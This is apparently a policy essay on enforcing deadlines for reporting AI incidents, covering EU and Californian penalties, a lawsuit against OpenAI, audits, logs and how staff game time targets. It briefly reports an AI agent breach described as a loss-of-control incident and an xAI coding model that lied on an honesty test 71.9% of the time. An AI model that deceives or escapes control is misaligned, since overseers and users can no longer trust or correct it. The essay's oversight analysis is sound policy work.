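The right to complain in the EU is limited because the AI Office's online complaints tool excludes the obligations of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on a model have their own channel for complaints about those obligations. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer can use a separate whistleblower tool, which lets them follow their report and answer questions anonymously. A member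 of the public cannot use any of these three channels to complain that a developer reported a model incident three weeks late.

### Fines on developers

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to comply with a request for information, ignores a request to restrict a model, or refuses access for testing.

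Lateness is easiest to prove for information requests because each one must state a deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. To prove that an incident report was late, the Commission would first have to establish when the developer became aware of the incident.

A single fine is a fairly weak tool against delay. The Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets the amount, but the fine doesn't automatically grow with each day a company is late, as a daily penalty would. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in a sentence about calculating amounts, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines.

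California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the statute as Bot Mutiny quotes it. Both penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents but does not face these penalties for reporting late.

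These sums are small for the companies concerned. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she put Anthropic's revenue at the time at close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and 3% of its turnover would be around $600 million.

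In both states, the office that receives the reports can see from the dates that one was late, but only the attorney general can sue, and the office doesn't have to tell the attorney general. A short rule requiring the office to pass on every late report would fix this.

By early December 2026, no fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and no penalty under SB 53 had been reported. The Commission had held its power to impose fines for only four months. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its maker can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine, which seems right for any company with one main product.

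### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November 2026, but under older law. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that he relies on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

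This route is attractive partly because it is fast. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, and he sued within four months of the announcement. The possible consequence is also much larger than $1 million. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

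The investigation also shows that a company can be accused of responding on time but without substance. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI met the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested that allegation.

General law is useful when an incident falls outside the specialised statute, as this one apparently did, but it is a poor substitute for a deadline. The judge will decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unfair or dangerous, and nuisance law doesn't specify how many hours a developer has to report.

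Governor Gavin Newsom wants stronger specialised rules. His September executive order asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach to the legal definition (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight*, 2026). The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order an immediate shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

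### Suing a slow authority

Sometimes the authority is late. In the United States, a federal court can order an agency to take action that it has "unreasonably delayed". Judges usually apply six considerations from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 appeals court case, which lawyers call the TRAC factors:

1. The time the agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. If Congress has set a timetable, that can show what is reasonable.
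3. Delay is less tolerable when it affects human health and welfare than when it affects only money.
4. The court considers what other, perhaps more urgent, work the agency would have to put off.
5. The court considers whom the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The agency's delay can be unreasonable even if it acted in good faith.

The third factor would help someone complaining about a dangerous AI system. The fourth often helps the agency, especially one with a backlog. In 1991 the same appeals court found that the Food and Drug Administration had missed a statutory deadline for acting on a generic drug company's applications, but refused to order faster work because that would only have moved the company ahead of others in line.

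Even a successful case can take years. In 2009 campaigners asked the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its standards for lead in household dust, which can damage children's brains. The agency agreed to act that year but had issued nothing by August 2016, when the campaigners sued (*A Community Voice*). In December 2017 the court found the delay unreasonable and gave the agency 90 days to propose a rule and another year to finish it. The final rule came in June 2019, almost three years after the lawsuit and nearly ten after the request.

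A court can only order a specific action that the agency has a duty to take. If a statute says an office "may" look into a report, there is usually nothing to enforce. The FRONTIER Act's 14-day limit for answering a developer's application to lift an emergency order would be much easier to enforce, since it specifies the action and the deadline. The TRAC factors apply to federal agencies, so someone suing California's or New York's office would have to rely on state law.

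Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a complainant can bring an "action for failure to act" against an EU institution. The complainant must first call on the institution to act. If it hasn't taken a position within two months, the complainant has two more months to sue.

Sweden used this procedure in a dispute over chemicals that disrupt hormones. EU law required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying them by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, arguing that it needed to assess the effects first, and Sweden sued in July 2014. The EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015, about 17 months later. The Commission adopted criteria for one of the main groups of products in September 2017, nearly four years late.

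The pharmacist would have a harder time in court than Sweden, because a member state can sue without showing a personal interest, while a private person generally has to show that the missing decision would have been addressed to her or would have concerned her directly and individually. The AI Act mostly lets the Commission choose whether to act on a warning, which weakens her case further. A letter saying that officials are still considering the matter wouldn't end the case, but a clear refusal would, and she would then have to challenge the refusal separately.

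Neither remedy helps with a fault that may overdose a child next week. A procedure for urgent cases must trigger some action on the day the time limit passes. The simplest is to move every overdue case automatically to a named official outside the original team, who must decide within two days and tell the reporter why the case was late.

### xAI's missed deadline

Companies' voluntary promises usually have no consequences. On 10 February 2025, for example, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2025), published a draft safety framework and promised an updated version within three months. The draft covered only models that were not yet in development.

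Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that, according to The Midas Project, the company had published no update by 10 May. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company released Grok 4 in July without any. xAI's fuller *Risk Management Framework* is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. Gallagher counts it as six months late, because companies had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish such frameworks by February 2025.

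The August version contained a firm rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that about a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the threshold didn't apply to coding models. She argues that losing control is, if anything, a greater danger with models that act by themselves.

The May promise was public and named both a company and a fixed date, so an outside group, the Midas Project, could spot the missed deadline within days. But no rule then let anyone penalise xAI for missing it, so the group could only publicise the failure. xAI published the framework more than three months later.

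Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework, comply with it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. xAI has a version of its framework dated two days before the law took effect, which declares that it complies with the law. A later version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June, well within the year. This is only one company, and it may have planned these updates anyway, but the legal deadline seems to have worked better than the company's own deadline.

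SB 53 still holds a company only to the commitments it chooses to write. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for politicians to set good standards. That argument is reasonable for technical thresholds, such as the passing score on an honesty test, but much weaker for response times. How long a hospital can safely wait for a reply doesn't change with each new model, so a legislature could set a maximum and leave the technical content to the companies.

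### Logs and audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Checking whether a developer met its time limits requires at least a log with the time of the first alert, each rating, each decision and each message to the reporter.

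The developer keeps the log, so it can also alter the entries. To make changes detectable at almost no cost, software can compute a hash of each day's entries every night. A hash is a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the entries later. The developer sends each hash to an outside auditor, who learns nothing useful from it about the cases. A year later, the auditor receives the log, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the ones it already has. A mismatch means that someone has changed the record. This method can't show that an entry was true when it was written, so the auditor should also check some entries against records that the developer doesn't control, such as the pharmacist's sent email.

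Auditors can check compliance with time limits without reading every case. If a company misses its limit in 10% of cases, an auditor who picks 30 cases at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one late one. The most severe incidents should be rare enough for the auditor to check them all.

California signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law will have to register from 2029, although the governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward. Auditors can't check their own earlier work or take a job if they have a financial interest in the result, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. But the laws don't require any developer to have an audit. Illinois this year became the first state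 to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the Californian laws, raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A state office could reduce it by choosing the auditor and billing the company. Gallagher also points out that an audit against an empty standard will always produce a pass, so an auditor can't check response times if the framework doesn't set any.

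In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain how California could implement SB 53. They describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. They think early choices, including how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how officials sort incoming reports, will shape the system for years. They also want California to build its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

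The level of detail in a framework matters most for response times. The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, so if a state expected every framework to give a time for each step, those times would become legal deadlines. The state might need a new law to require this, but officials could start by publishing a model framework with the times filled in.

### Published statistics

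The public records exemptions in California and New York protect security details and probably encourage frank reporting, but they also prevent journalists from obtaining a report to check how long it took to arrive.

Response times contain almost nothing an attacker could use, so the states could publish them without publishing the reports themselves. The yearly summaries would need the number of reports, the share that arrived late, the longest delay, and how long officials took to respond. An average alone would be misleading. If an office answers nine cases in two days each and one in 92 days, the average is 11 days, which describes none of them. Anonymity is difficult when only a few companies report, since readers may guess which one was late. For a missed legal deadline, it seems fair to name the company anyway.

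Statistics could also make slow responses more expensive for developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident data. If an insurer could see that one developer took three times as long as its rivals to contain faults, it might charge that developer more without waiting for an attorney general to sue.

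### GovAI's proposals

GovAI thinks current rules don't reliably lead to thorough investigations. The inquiries after the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions unanswered. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation. GovAI's September brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An outside investigator could establish when staff first had reason to act, which is the date a company that responded late is most likely to get wrong in its own favour.

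GovAI also wants regulators to specify what data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, a company might delete the alerts that would show when the response period should have started. For response times, the list could be limited to the alerts, the ratings and staff messages about the case. Five years would be a sensible minimum for keeping these records, since the Commission has that long to fine a model developer.

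A third proposal is to pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some protection from penalties or lawsuits if they report early and candidly. This would make the fines a weaker deterrent, and a badly drafted version would let a careless company avoid penalties just by filing a report. The protection should therefore depend on meeting the deadline. A developer could be exempt from penalties for what its report reveals if it reports within 72 hours and doesn't leave out facts its staff already knew. It would still have to repair the fault and compensate anyone it harmed.

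Finally, GovAI recommends that developers plan fixes for failures, that someone check whether those fixes are made, and that other developers learn from the failures. For the dosing error, an official would check after, say, 60 days how many hospitals still ran the faulty version, because a developer could meet every deadline for replying and reporting and still leave the assistant unchanged.

### Meeting a target on paper

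Staff under pressure to meet a time limit can also change what counts as meeting it. If the limit in the pharmacist's case were three days for an urgent report and 30 for a routine one, staff could do this in at least three ways.

| Method | What staff do | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Early closure | Close the case on the last day as "no fault found" without testing anything | Count the cases reopened within 90 days, and time them from the first report |
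| Downgraded severity | Change "urgent" to "routine" on day 2, so that the limit becomes 30 days | Publish results by the original rating as well as the final one |
| Holding reply | Send "We are looking into this" and record it as the answer | Count only replies that state what staff checked and what they will do |

Suppose an authority receives 100 urgent reports in a year and can finish only 80 of them in time. Staff close ten of the others on the last day allowed without testing them, and regrade eight more as routine. The authority can then report that it finished 90 of 92 urgent cases on time, a success rate of 98%, even though nobody has worked any faster and 20 people are still waiting for a proper answer.

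This can happen without bad faith. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" the policy created to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a different finding could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements. But a triage officer who knows that an "urgent" rating will make three people work the weekend is under the same kind of pressure. Staff should still be free to lower a wrong rating if a second person agrees and they give the reason in writing.

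A holding reply should have its own short limit and shouldn't stop the longer one.

In the 2000s, the government set a four-hour limit for treating emergency patients in English hospitals. The count started when a patient entered the department, so some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff could see them in time. Under a later rule, the count starts no more than 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives. Anyone who sets a time limit for AI safety reviews should expect to fix a similar loophole, and should read a sample of cases after six months to find it.
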